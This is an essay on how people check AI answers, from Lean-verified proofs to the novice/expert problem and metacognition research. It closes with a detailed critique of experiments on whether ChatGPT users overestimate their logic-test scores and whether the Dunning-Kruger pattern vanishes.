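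No program could confirm that the statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so experts in Lean and number theory had to check that. It helped that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the statement the year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude managed to prove.

A statement can look fine and still be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that leaves out "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a statement that is accidentally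 too easy can have a valid proof.

A simpler risk is that the code proves something else. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does. Some statements are also very long. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

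Lean greatly reduces the knowledge needed to check a proof, but some is still required. Nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but a mathematician who understands it and reads Lean can confirm that this proof is right. A person who knows no number theory has to take that mathematician's word for it.

AI has also greatly reduced the work of preparing such checks. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people spent about 20 work-years writing the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So in mathematics, people can increasingly ask an AI for both an answer and a way to check it.

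### When only an expert could check

Most questions people bring to a chatbot have no automatic checker like Lean. Suppose a man asks why his calf has hurt since a long flight, and the chatbot replies that he has strained a muscle and should rest. To judge this answer, he would have to know that a blood clot can cause similar pain and how doctors tell the two apart. He would have needed the same knowledge to answer the question himself.

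Legal and historical judgements are often hard to check without expertise, even when they contain many facts that anyone can look up. An employee who asks whether her dismissal was unfair can find the statute and see that the chatbot quoted it correctly, but she still won't know how courts apply "reasonable" to a case like hers. Someone can confirm every date in an account of how a war began without knowing whether the account gives too much weight to one cause.

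Omissions are harder to catch than errors, because there is no wrong sentence to find. A tenant might ask a chatbot to explain her lease and get a correct explanation of all 20 clauses. A lawyer would notice that the lease has no clause allowing her to leave early, but the tenant could check every line of the explanation, find it accurate, and sign the lease. The players of Dunning and Caputo's word game were in the same position, because they could not count the words they had not thought of.

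Wentworth (2024), an AI safety researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this is the normal situation. Wentworth expects that close study of almost any object in the house, from the keyboard to the fridge, would reveal a flaw that matters to its owner but that the owner had never noticed. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. For example, a chair and desk may leave a person's neck at an awkward angle. People adjust without thinking, and when their necks hurt hours later, they have to investigate to find out why. Wentworth thinks this undermines the hope, which the essay attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that people can safely hand over AI safety research to AI systems, because they would get work with flaws they didn't know to look for.

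Several readers objected to this argument. One observed that it is much easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Another said they would care about hidden faults in a fridge only if making a better fridge were easier than noticing them. These are good replies to the claim that checking is no easier than making, but checking can be easier than making and still be too hard for the buyer. Wentworth answered that the properties people can easily check seldom include all the important ones, and that a single hidden property is enough to cause disaster if everything depends on it. That applies to the man with the sore calf, who could confirm everything else the chatbot told him about muscle strains.

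It seems doubtful that most goods are as bad as Wentworth thinks, and the essay gives examples rather than a count. Its argument about where to look is sound however many goods are that bad. A novice can check an answer against her own list of requirements, but knowing what should be on the list is part of an expert's knowledge.

### What a check requires

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For the double curse, sorting tasks by what the checker needs is more useful.

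| What the check needs | Examples | What the novice must be able to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | The price of the ball, a finished sudoku | Understand the question and follow simple rules | The question leaves out something important |
| A trusted source | The pronoun in a letter, a quotation | Find the right passage and apply it to her case | The source is wrong, or she misreads it |
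| An experiment | A repair, a recipe, a computer program | Try it and recognise success | The result comes too late, or would have happened anyway |
| The expertise itself | The cause of a pain, a gap in a lease | Know what an expert knows | She has nowhere to begin |

The double curse applies fully only to the last row. To study the curse, AI researchers have therefore had specialists write science questions that outsiders can rarely answer, even with a search engine.

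Testing an answer by experiment can be slow or dangerous. You can tell a recipe is bad by eating the dish, but Wei points out that while anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, finding out whether it is healthy for the general population would take years. For the man with the sore calf, waiting to see whether he has a clot would be too dangerous.

A single AI answer usually belongs in more than one row. Advice about a medicine might include a dose that the patient can recalculate from her weight, a warning that she can find in the leaflet, and a judgement that she needs the medicine. If the dose and the warning are right, she may feel surer about the judgement. That is reasonable to the extent that answers with one mistake tend to contain others. But an AI that is excellent at arithmetic and poor at diagnosis would give her the same reassurance, and it would be misplaced.

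### Judging the source instead of the answer

A novice who cannot check an answer can still ask how much to trust whoever gave it. *LLM verification* (2025) states that nobody would need to rely on reputation if there were a perfect test of the quality of work. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in the novice/expert problem. He had human experts in mind, usually two who disagree. A chatbot user typically has one answer but can easily get a second opinion from another chatbot or a person.

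A novice cannot tell whether many of an expert's premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. But she may notice that one expert answers every point the other makes and the other never replies, which Goldman counts as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He puts much less faith in quick and smooth delivery, and with chatbots it is worthless as evidence. Having two chatbots criticise each other's answers might reproduce the useful part of a debate, although Levy considers novices' attempts to settle an expert dispute on its merits extremely unpromising.

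**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's followers believe whatever he does, so asking a hundred of them gives no more evidence than asking the guru. Suppose a novice has no view on a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot that is right nine times in ten answers "yes". The odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of yes. A second "yes" from an equally accurate chatbot that makes its mistakes independently raises the odds to 81 to 1. If the second chatbot is a copy of the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

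Real chatbots probably fall in between, since companies train them on much of the same text. If the second one agreed with the first 95% of the time when the first was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, the odds would rise to 9 × 0.95 / 0.60, or about 14 to 1. Agreement between the Lean checkers is more useful, because different people wrote them and would be unlikely to make the same mistake. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and finds an illegitimate assumption in the formal argument. One might also object that people sometimes choose their guru for good reasons, in which case a large following is some evidence in his favour, but that objection doesn't seem to apply to two copies of a chatbot.

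**Appraisals by other experts** include degrees and licences for people. The closest equivalents for AI are test scores and outside evaluations, which are easy to find. It is also reasonable to assume that someone with a medical degree has many abilities that no exam covered, because everyone with that degree went through years of similar training. It is riskier to assume this of an AI system with the same exam result.

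**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded a report. She can also find out which company makes a chatbot, but that tells her little about whether it is biased on her particular question. Goldman also warns that agreement within a field is less valuable when the whole field shares a bias, and systems trained on similar text may well share some biases.

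Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, though it is puzzling how someone with no knowledge of a subject could tell whether the expert's past answers were right. He answers that a novice may be able to check a statement later, even if they can't check it now. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong can see that the mechanic's repair worked. Since there were countless possible repairs, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Goldman adds that the repair should fix the problem sooner than leaving it alone would have. This is harder to establish when treating colds and bad backs, which often get better on their own.

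A chatbot's record is in some ways easier to examine than a surgeon's, because a user can ask it a hundred questions in an afternoon and compare the replies with answers she already has. But in ordinary use she gets a skewed record, because she notices when its code crashes more easily than when it overlooks something in her lease. The company may also replace the model, and then some of her evidence is about a system she no longer uses.

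### When it is right to defer

The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily "blind", since she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can have her own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. For example, a passenger who knows nothing about aerodynamics has excellent reason to trust an airline's engineers. If an AI has a good record on a certain kind of question, and the novice is usually wrong about such questions, she does better to accept its answers than to follow her own opinion, even if she cannot spot any of its mistakes.

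An invented example shows how much a novice's own judgement would add. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A novice rejects 3 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. Of the 88 answers she accepts, 81 (92%) are right. An expert rejects 8 of the wrong answers and 3 of the right ones. Of the 89 answers the expert accepts, 87 (98%) are right.

Now suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and the novice and the expert each reject the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. Out of 1,000 answers, 990 are right and 10 are wrong.

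| | Accepted | Right among the accepted | Rejected | Right among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 100 answers, AI 90% right | 88 | 81 (92%) | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Expert, 100 answers, AI 90% right | 89 | 87 (98%) | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Novice, 1,000 answers, AI 99% right | 898 | 891 (99.2%) | 102 | 99 (97%) |
| Expert, 1,000 answers, AI 99% right | 959 | 957 (99.8%) | 41 | 33 (80%) |

With the better AI, 99 of the novice's 102 rejections are mistakes. Her judgement is no worse than before, and she is still three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers are now so much more common than wrong ones that the small share she rejects outnumbers the errors she catches. Even most of the expert's rejections are now mistakes.

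Whether rejecting an answer helps the novice depends on what she does next. If she substitutes her own answer, she gains only if she is right more often than the answers she rejected. Those were right 75% of the time with the weaker AI and 97% of the time with the stronger one, and someone who had to ask is unlikely to do that well. If she goes without an answer, she loses 9 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones with the weaker AI, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. With the stronger AI, it must do more than 33 times as much. That is implausible for a pronoun in a letter but quite possible for the dose of a dangerous medicine.

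She could also look up the answers she doubts or ask someone about them. With the weaker AI, she would then investigate 12 answers instead of 100 and, if her sources were good, correct 3 of the 10 errors without losing any right answers. She would still miss the other seven. A novice who defers completely misses all ten, so the detection claim is entirely true of her, but she may still be right to defer.

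The example may overstate how well the novice does with the stronger AI. As AI systems improve, the obvious mistakes probably disappear first, so she might catch fewer than three in ten of those that remain. The example also assumes that she knows nothing about where the errors are likely to be. Suppose instead that 80 of the first 100 questions are common ones, on which the AI gets 78 right, and 20 are unusual ones, on which it gets 12 right. A novice who has learned this from its record can accept every answer to a common question without judging it and take the unusual questions to a person. Of the 80 answers she accepts, 97.5% are right, almost the same as for the expert.

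## Theory: what using generative AI demands of self-monitoring

A person can miss an error because she lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because nothing prompts her to look. The man with the bat-and-ball puzzle won't add up the prices to check his answer unless he doubts it. Psychological research on self-monitoring suggests that people feel less doubt when they receive a finished answer.

### Where doubt comes from

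*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) argues that how certain people feel that their work on a problem is going well affects whether they stop, keep thinking or ask for help. They cannot see directly whether they are right, so they base this feeling on cues such as how quickly an answer came.

In a typical experiment on such cues, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) used this method with 40 students, who judged whether conclusions followed from premises. For example, if all weeds are oak trees and all oak trees are flowers, it doesn't follow that all flowers are weeds. Answers that came faster felt slightly more right. On a seven-point scale, students gave an average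 rating of 5.4 to the answers they later kept and 3.9 to those they later changed.

On half the questions, the researchers slowed the computer mouse so that answering took about three seconds longer. Ratings of how right the answers felt averaged 5.1 either way. The feeling therefore seems to arise while people produce an answer, the step a chatbot takes over.

Competing answers are another cue. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that people who solve trick puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are very confident. In three of its four studies, they were more confident than people who solved similar puzzles without a trick, probably because they had also thought of the tempting answer and seen why it was wrong. People who give the tempting answer are overconfident, but they may still sense a problem. Ackerman and Thompson cite experiments in which people felt more strongly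 that they had made a mistake after wrong answers than after right ones.

Getting stuck should be the clearest warning, but people often ignore it. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people lower their standards the longer they work on a problem, and eventually give answers in which they have as little as 20% confidence, even when they could reply "I don't know".

Ackerman explains in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* that these feelings are only as accurate as the cues behind them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ease is often a good sign when people are remembering something, but it creates an illusion of correctness when they reason in a hurry. Doubt doesn't guarantee improvement. In the experiment by Stewart and colleagues, about 60% of the students' first answers were right, rising to about 62% after they had unlimited time to rethink. Guessing would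 have given 50%.

### What a ready-made answer takes away

Suppose a woman tries to work out alone why cloudy nights are warmer than clear ones. She quickly thinks that clouds keep the heat in, but slows down when she asks herself how. Clouds might hold warm air down like a lid, or they might be warm themselves. She can't decide, and the explanation she writes is so vague that she doesn't quite believe it.

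If she asks a chatbot instead, within seconds it gives her a clear paragraph explaining that the ground gives off infrared radiation, and that clouds absorb much of it and send some back down. The explanation is correct, but a wrong one would feel much the same to read. She doesn't hesitate, because she isn't searching for an answer. She has no rival explanation in mind, because the chatbot's arrives before she has thought of any, and she never gets far enough to be stuck.

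Getting an answer easily can make people more confident. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a proposed answer more likely to be correct because it appeared sooner after the problem. They suggest that quick, fluent AI output may likewise make users more confident in the output and in their ability to judge it. In 2023, when they wrote this, it was a hypothesis based on research on other tasks, and they called for experiments to test it. Long output may add to the problem, because if people lower their standards when a problem takes more effort, they may skim a ten-page report even though they would have checked a single sentence.

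Readers can still doubt a chatbot's answer. A physicist would question the claim that clouds keep the ground warm by absorbing ultraviolet light, because it conflicts with something she knows. Hesitating or getting stuck while working out an answer requires no knowledge of physics, and probably happens more often to people who have none. A finished answer therefore removes the warnings a novice would have had, and the doubt that remains mostly helps experts.

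### Prompting, evaluating and deciding

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare using generative AI to managing a team. A manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks that other people can understand, judge the results, and decide which work to delegate. They argue that AI users face the same demands when they write a prompt, evaluate the output, and decide whether to use AI at all.

Suppose a café owner wants to know whether to keep a loyalty card that gives customers every tenth coffee free. She gives a chatbot her sales records since the card's launch. It replies that card holders buy six coffees a month and other customers two, so the card triples what a customer buys. This doesn't follow, because people who already bought a lot of coffee had the most reason to take a card. They may have bought six a month before it existed. A current chatbot might well point this out, but the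 owner would not notice if it didn't.

| Stage | What she can do by paying attention | Where she needs to know some statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | Say that she wants to decide whether to keep the card, and ask separately about its costs and extra sales | Realise that she needs sales records from before the launch |
| Evaluating the output | Notice that it counts 340 card holders when she printed only 300 cards | Notice that card holders and other customers were different to begin with |
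| Deciding whether to use AI | Notice that she has spent an hour on prompts for a sum she could do on paper | Know that adding up sales is routine, but finding out what caused them is not |

Her lack of knowledge causes problems before she sees any output. Without the earlier records, she can't get a sound estimate of the card's effect however she words the prompt, and checking every figure in the reply won't show her what is wrong.

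Some of the difficulty of writing prompts is unrelated to subject knowledge. In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, described by Tankelevitch and colleagues, people without expertise tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. They struggled to get started and drew firm conclusions from very little experience. Some avoided certain wording even after an interviewer had shown them that it worked. This part of the framework is the most dated, because current chatbots often ask what the user wants and divide up the work themselves. The user then has to judge whether the chatbot's plan suits her purpose, so part of the demand moves from prompting to evaluation.

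To evaluate an AI's answer, a novice has to adjust her confidence in her own judgement as well as in the output. If the answer looks odd, she may not know whether her prompt was unclear, whether the chatbot is bad at such questions, or whether a second try would go better. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which chess players' reliance on an AI's advice depended on their confidence in themselves, while their confidence in the AI made no significant difference. In another study, people who had not learned how accurate an AI was judged it by how often it agreed with them, but only if they were confident in their own answers. This is a poor test for a confident novice, because she will trust the AI most when it makes the same mistakes she does. Both studies used AI systems that recommend a decision, and in 2023 Tankelevitch and colleagues knew of no comparable experiments on systems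 that write whole texts.

The owner could meet the demand for well-adjusted confidence without learning any statistics. She would only have to recognise that she can't tell whether the comparison is fair, and ask someone who can. This is much easier than finding the flaw, but something still has to prompt her to question the comparison, and the reply is written as if the matter were settled.

Deciding when to use AI also depends on self-assessment. In research on other aids, people with less confidence in their abilities set more reminders and looked up more information. For reminders, this held even among people who performed equally well. The early evidence on AI was mixed. Some less experienced programmers turned to an AI assistant before attempting a task themselves, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no sign that novices relied too much on AI while learning to program.

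Tankelevitch and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. Their framework is a useful list of places where self-monitoring can fail, but they do not estimate how often each failure happens or how much harm it does.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

People overrated their understanding long before chatbots existed. In a 2002 study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of every item. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

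People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. A later calculation from two of the studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Other researchers have found the same illusion with many more topics, including the consequences of policies.

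The usual explanation is that people know roughly what a thing does and mistake this for knowing how it works. They discover what they don't know when they try to explain it, as the woman did when she asked herself how clouds keep heat in. If a chatbot supplies the explanation, she has no reason to attempt one herself.

People who have studied a subject can have this illusion too. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics, possibly because people claim to understand what they feel they ought to understand. Gaviria and Corredor had found support for this explanation in earlier work, but not in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, in which the illusion was no larger for historical events that people are expected to be able to explain.

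Knowing that somebody else has the answer may also make people overrate their own understanding. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their ability to explain natural phenomena higher when they were told that experts understood them. The psychologist Matthew Fisher, with Goddu and Keil, studied the effects of internet access in nine experiments published in 2015. People who had searched online for explanations later rated their knowledge of a second, unrelated set of questions higher than people who had not searched did. The researchers concluded that searchers mistook information on the internet for their own knowledge.

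Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that nobody scored any answers in these experiments. The searches could hardly have taught people about the unrelated questions, so the searchers' higher ratings do suggest that searching affected self-assessment. But without scores, the experiments couldn't show whether the searchers rated themselves too high or the others rated themselves too low.

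One of the two had already run an experiment that scored 184 people's answers. Internet users gave better answers to the questions they looked up, but overestimated how good those answers were. The effect did not carry over to later, unrelated questions, so the experiment failed to replicate the most striking part of the 2015 result.

Mattes and Pieschl then had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet, and compared their confidence with independent raters' scores. People overestimated themselves by 0.55 points on average with the internet and by 0.25 without it, on scales that went up to seven. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. People's judgements became more accurate when they received the raters' scoring guide, so part of the apparent overconfidence may have come from participants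 and raters having different ideas of what makes a good explanation.

In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. Searching may also affect how people judge their memory. In the first of a series of experiments by Ward, described in The Psychologist, people who had answered ten quiz questions with Google's help were more confident in their own memory than people who had answered without it. They had also got more questions right, which might itself have raised their confidence.

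These studies give moderate support to the idea that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge, but little reason to think the effect is large. The effect may be weaker with chatbots than with search engines if people's confidence comes from the activity of searching, because a chatbot chooses the terms and websites for them. It may be stronger if their confidence comes from finding an answer easily.

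### When good work stops being a clue

When AI improves a novice's work, both she and her readers lose a clue to her competence. Koch calls the result "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling", in which people's output improves much more than their understanding, their opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output, and the match between their confidence and their competence gets worse or stays poor.

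The Dunning-Kruger graph has only one line for actual performance, but when people use AI, their performance could mean what they achieve with it or what they can do without it. Suppose a novice and an expert each answer 20 logic questions with an AI's help, and both estimate that they got 17 right.

| | Right without AI | Right with AI | Estimate | Error about the score with AI | Error if the estimate is taken as own ability |
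|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 | 15 | 17 | +2 | +11 |
| Expert | 14 | 16 | 17 | +1 | +3 |

The novice and the expert overestimate their scores with AI by almost the same amount, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern nearly disappears. But if they take the estimate as a measure of their own ability, the novice is off by almost four times as much as the expert. Those who believe AI flattens the pattern and those who believe AI steepens it could both be right, because they may be describing different errors.

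Koch's evidence for a flatter pattern comes from experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on scores achieved with ChatGPT's help. Koch explains the pattern by saying that weaker users gain confidence from the good answers they now produce. The invented example shows a simpler possibility. The AI has brought the two scores within a point of each other, so there is little room for the errors to differ, whatever the users think of themselves.

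The idea that people's opinion of themselves follows their output also doesn't explain why they overestimate their assisted scores. Those scores measure the output, so people who judged its quality correctly would estimate their scores correctly too. To overestimate them, people must be responding to something else, such as how good the answers look. Koch blames fluent, confident prose for much of the overconfidence, but the formal definition uses a single quantity for output and doesn't separate its quality from its appearance.

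Koch's paper contains no new data, and the values in its graphs are illustrative. Its evidence comes from separate experiments by other researchers. In an experiment with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised mathematics with a standard chatbot later did 17% worse without it than students who had never had it. Koch hypothesizes that a single process connects such results, but acknowledges that several of the studies cover only part of it and that the most direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured both people's understanding and their opinion of it, and found that students using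 a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

The model makes testable predictions. For example, explanations that show users where their reasoning differs from the AI's should improve calibration, while explanations that are merely fluent should mostly raise confidence. Koch also expects less decoupling among people who have other evidence of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback. The double curse leads to the same prediction about experts, but because they can see the errors. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to give equally knowledgeable people the same answers in polished and clumsy prose, and see whether the wording alone changed how well they thought they had done.

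## Experiments on self-assessment after AI help

Two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues bear most directly on the self-estimate claim. People answered 20 logic questions with ChatGPT's help and overestimated their scores by about four questions. In the second experiment, a group without AI overestimated by the same amount. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports the first result but not the second.

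### Logic questions with ChatGPT

In Study 1, the researchers recruited people in the United States online and analysed the results of 246 of them. Participants answered the law school admission questions that Jansen and colleagues had given to people without AI. In one question, they had to work out what an author implies by arguing that people can fool a lie detector. Each question appeared beside a chat window with GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model at the time. Participants had to send at least one message per question, and could use a button to copy the question and paste it into the chat. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain".

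Participants using ChatGPT got 12.98 questions right on average. That was better than Jansen's participants, who averaged 9.45 without it, but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. On average, participants thought they had got 16.50 right, though nobody got more than 16.

Their confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. Their average AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence did no better than chance.

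Participants also overestimated ChatGPT, which helps explain why they overestimated their own scores. On average, they thought it would have got 17.7 questions right alone, about four too many. (Some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the top scorers, whose answers show no sign of this, averaged 18.) Someone who takes most of her answers from a chatbot has to judge the chatbot to judge her own score. If she thinks it gets 18 right when it gets fewer than 14, she will overestimate her score even if she judges her own ability accurately.

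There is little sign that using ChatGPT changed how people saw their ability to answer without AI. Before the test, they thought they would get 11.64 questions right without it, and afterwards they thought they would have got 11.61. Both estimates were probably too high, given the average of 9.45 in Jansen's sample, but the lack of change counts against the idea that users quickly mistake an AI's ability for their own. Other kinds of help may have a different effect. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), a dissertation, cites research by Fisher and Oppenheimer in which outside help such as hints led people to overestimate their own abilities.

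### The group without AI

Study 1 had no control group, so the researchers could compare its participants only with Jansen's. For Study 2 they recruited 500 people and gave ChatGPT to half of them. They also promised extra pay for accurate score estimates, in case people in Study 1 had not bothered to think about theirs.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
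| Estimated right answers | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence, right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence, wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People using ChatGPT got 3.6 more answers right and estimated their scores almost exactly that much higher. They overestimated their scores about as much as people without AI did, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. These figures come from the preprint; *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the paper.

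Study 2 therefore supports the claim that people still overestimate their own performance when they use AI, but not the claim that AI causes them to overestimate it.

The unaided control group in Study 2 overestimated their scores by 3.9 questions, compared with 3.5 for the AI users in Study 1, who answered the same questions. Without this control group, AI would have appeared to more than double the error, because Jansen's participants overestimated by only about 1.4. But the two studies recruited different people and ran under different conditions, including the promise of extra pay. Any of these differences could have changed the estimates, so comparing the studies cannot isolate the effect of AI.

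Whether the two groups in Study 2 misjudged themselves equally depends on the measure. People with ChatGPT thought they had made 2.9 errors but had made 6.7, an underestimate of 57%. People without AI thought they had made 6.4 but had made 10.3, an underestimate of 38%. The ChatGPT users judged themselves less accurately by this measure, but more accurately if the slider ratings are read as percentages. Their confidence then averaged about 85%, and 67% of their answers were right, a gap of 18 points. For people without AI, the gap was about 27 points. This second comparison is rough, because a setting halfway between "unsure" and "certain" doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of being right.

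The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only five of the 250 with it, mostly because they had finished too quickly. Someone who rushes through the questions alone will probably score badly, while someone who rushes by copying ChatGPT's answers may score as well as anyone. The exclusions therefore probably made the unaided group more careful on average. If the rushed participants had stayed in, that group's overestimation might well have been larger.

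A second experiment with a control group supports the same conclusion. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant and then took a test unaided. The groups did not differ in the error in people's predictions of their test scores, or in their AUC.

Overestimation could also disappear without any improvement in self-monitoring. A current model would probably get nearly all of the 20 logic questions right. Someone who copied its answers and guessed that she had scored 17, as people in Study 2 did, would then be underestimating herself, even though she knew no more than they did about which answers were right.

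### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanish?

In the raw scores from Fernandes and colleagues' Study 1, the people who did worst still overestimated their performance the most. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that the Dunning-Kruger effect "ceased to exist" with AI, and Aalto University says it "vanishes".

The four groups were of very different sizes because many people had the same score. The 110 people in the lowest group averaged 10.8 right answers but estimated 15.3, overestimating by 4.5 questions. The 22 people in the highest group all got 16 right and estimated 17.7 on average, overestimating by 1.7. The lowest group also overestimated more than the highest in Study 2, both with AI and without it. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the groups was about half as large with AI.

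The claim that the effect vanished comes from a statistical model. The model gives each person a skill, θ, and the chance that she answers a question correctly is Φ(θ). The function Φ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, so that a skill of 0 means half the answers right. The share she believes she got right is

Φ((θ + b) / σ).

A positive bias b raises everybody's estimates. Fernandes and colleagues call σ "metacognitive noise". When σ is above 1, it pulls estimates towards the middle, so they differ less than people's scores do. The researchers count the Dunning-Kruger effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. If b is above 0 but σ is 1, everybody overestimates their skill by the same amount.

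The model's estimate of σ is 1.78 for Jansen's sample and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users in Study 1. In Study 2, it is 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The plausible range for the last estimate is 0.93 to 1.36, which includes 1 but also values that would indicate a modest Dunning-Kruger effect.

With the Study 2 estimates of b and σ, the formula shows how much this affects people with low, middling and high scores.

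| Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score with AI (b = 0.63, σ = 1.13) | Estimated score without AI (b = 0.75, σ = 1.53) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| 12 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| 18 | 19.1 | 18.2 |

The low scorer overestimates most in both columns, by about five questions. The high scorer overestimates a little more with AI than without it. Even if σ were exactly 1, the low scorer would be further off in questions, because somebody with 18 right can overestimate by two at most. So if the Dunning-Kruger pattern means that low scorers overestimate their scores most, it was still present with AI. The model shows that estimates followed scores somewhat more closely among people with AI.

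Even that is hard to measure when scores are so similar. In Study 2, the standard deviation of people's scores was 3.6 questions without AI and 2.4 with it. Most people with AI used the same model's answers, and their scores bunched around 14.

A more serious problem is that ChatGPT contributed to every score, so someone in the lowest group might have known less than the others, or might have known a fair amount but overruled ChatGPT when it was right. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they did. To test the double curse, they would have needed to measure each participant's ability without AI and then check whether the weaker reasoners were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers.

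### AI literacy and the chat logs

In a questionnaire, ChatGPT users rated how well they understood AI, could evaluate it critically and could use it in practice. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. One of the researchers calls this "a very striking effect" in the press release, and WBUR describes it as a link between AI literacy and a lower ability to assess one's performance.

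A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The link was weaker for critical evaluation, and for practical use it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The questionnaire also relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and someone inclined to rate herself highly will probably claim both a good understanding of AI and a good score. The researchers could have checked whether people who claimed to know a lot about AI also overestimated their scores when they worked without it, but they didn't give the unaided group the questionnaire.

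Study 2 provides slightly better evidence for a real effect. People who claimed more technical understanding also had lower AUCs, with a correlation of −0.21, and a general habit of claiming high scores wouldn't by itself make someone worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Study 1, however, the same correlation was −0.10 and could have been due to chance.

The chat logs from Study 1 contain 11,944 messages, or 2.4 per question. Almost three-quarters were close copies of the question. The other 3,074 included greetings, requests for clarification and questions about how sure ChatGPT was. When the researchers asked participants how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers. Another 22% said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% described it as a partner,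 with phrases such as "we did this".

The press release emphasises this behaviour more than the logs justify. It states that most users rarely sent more than one message per question, but the average was 2.4, so this can be true only if a minority sent a great many. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the average user, so people would have done better on average by copying every answer, although the press release presents blind trust as the main problem. Those who did copy misjudged how many of the copied answers were right.

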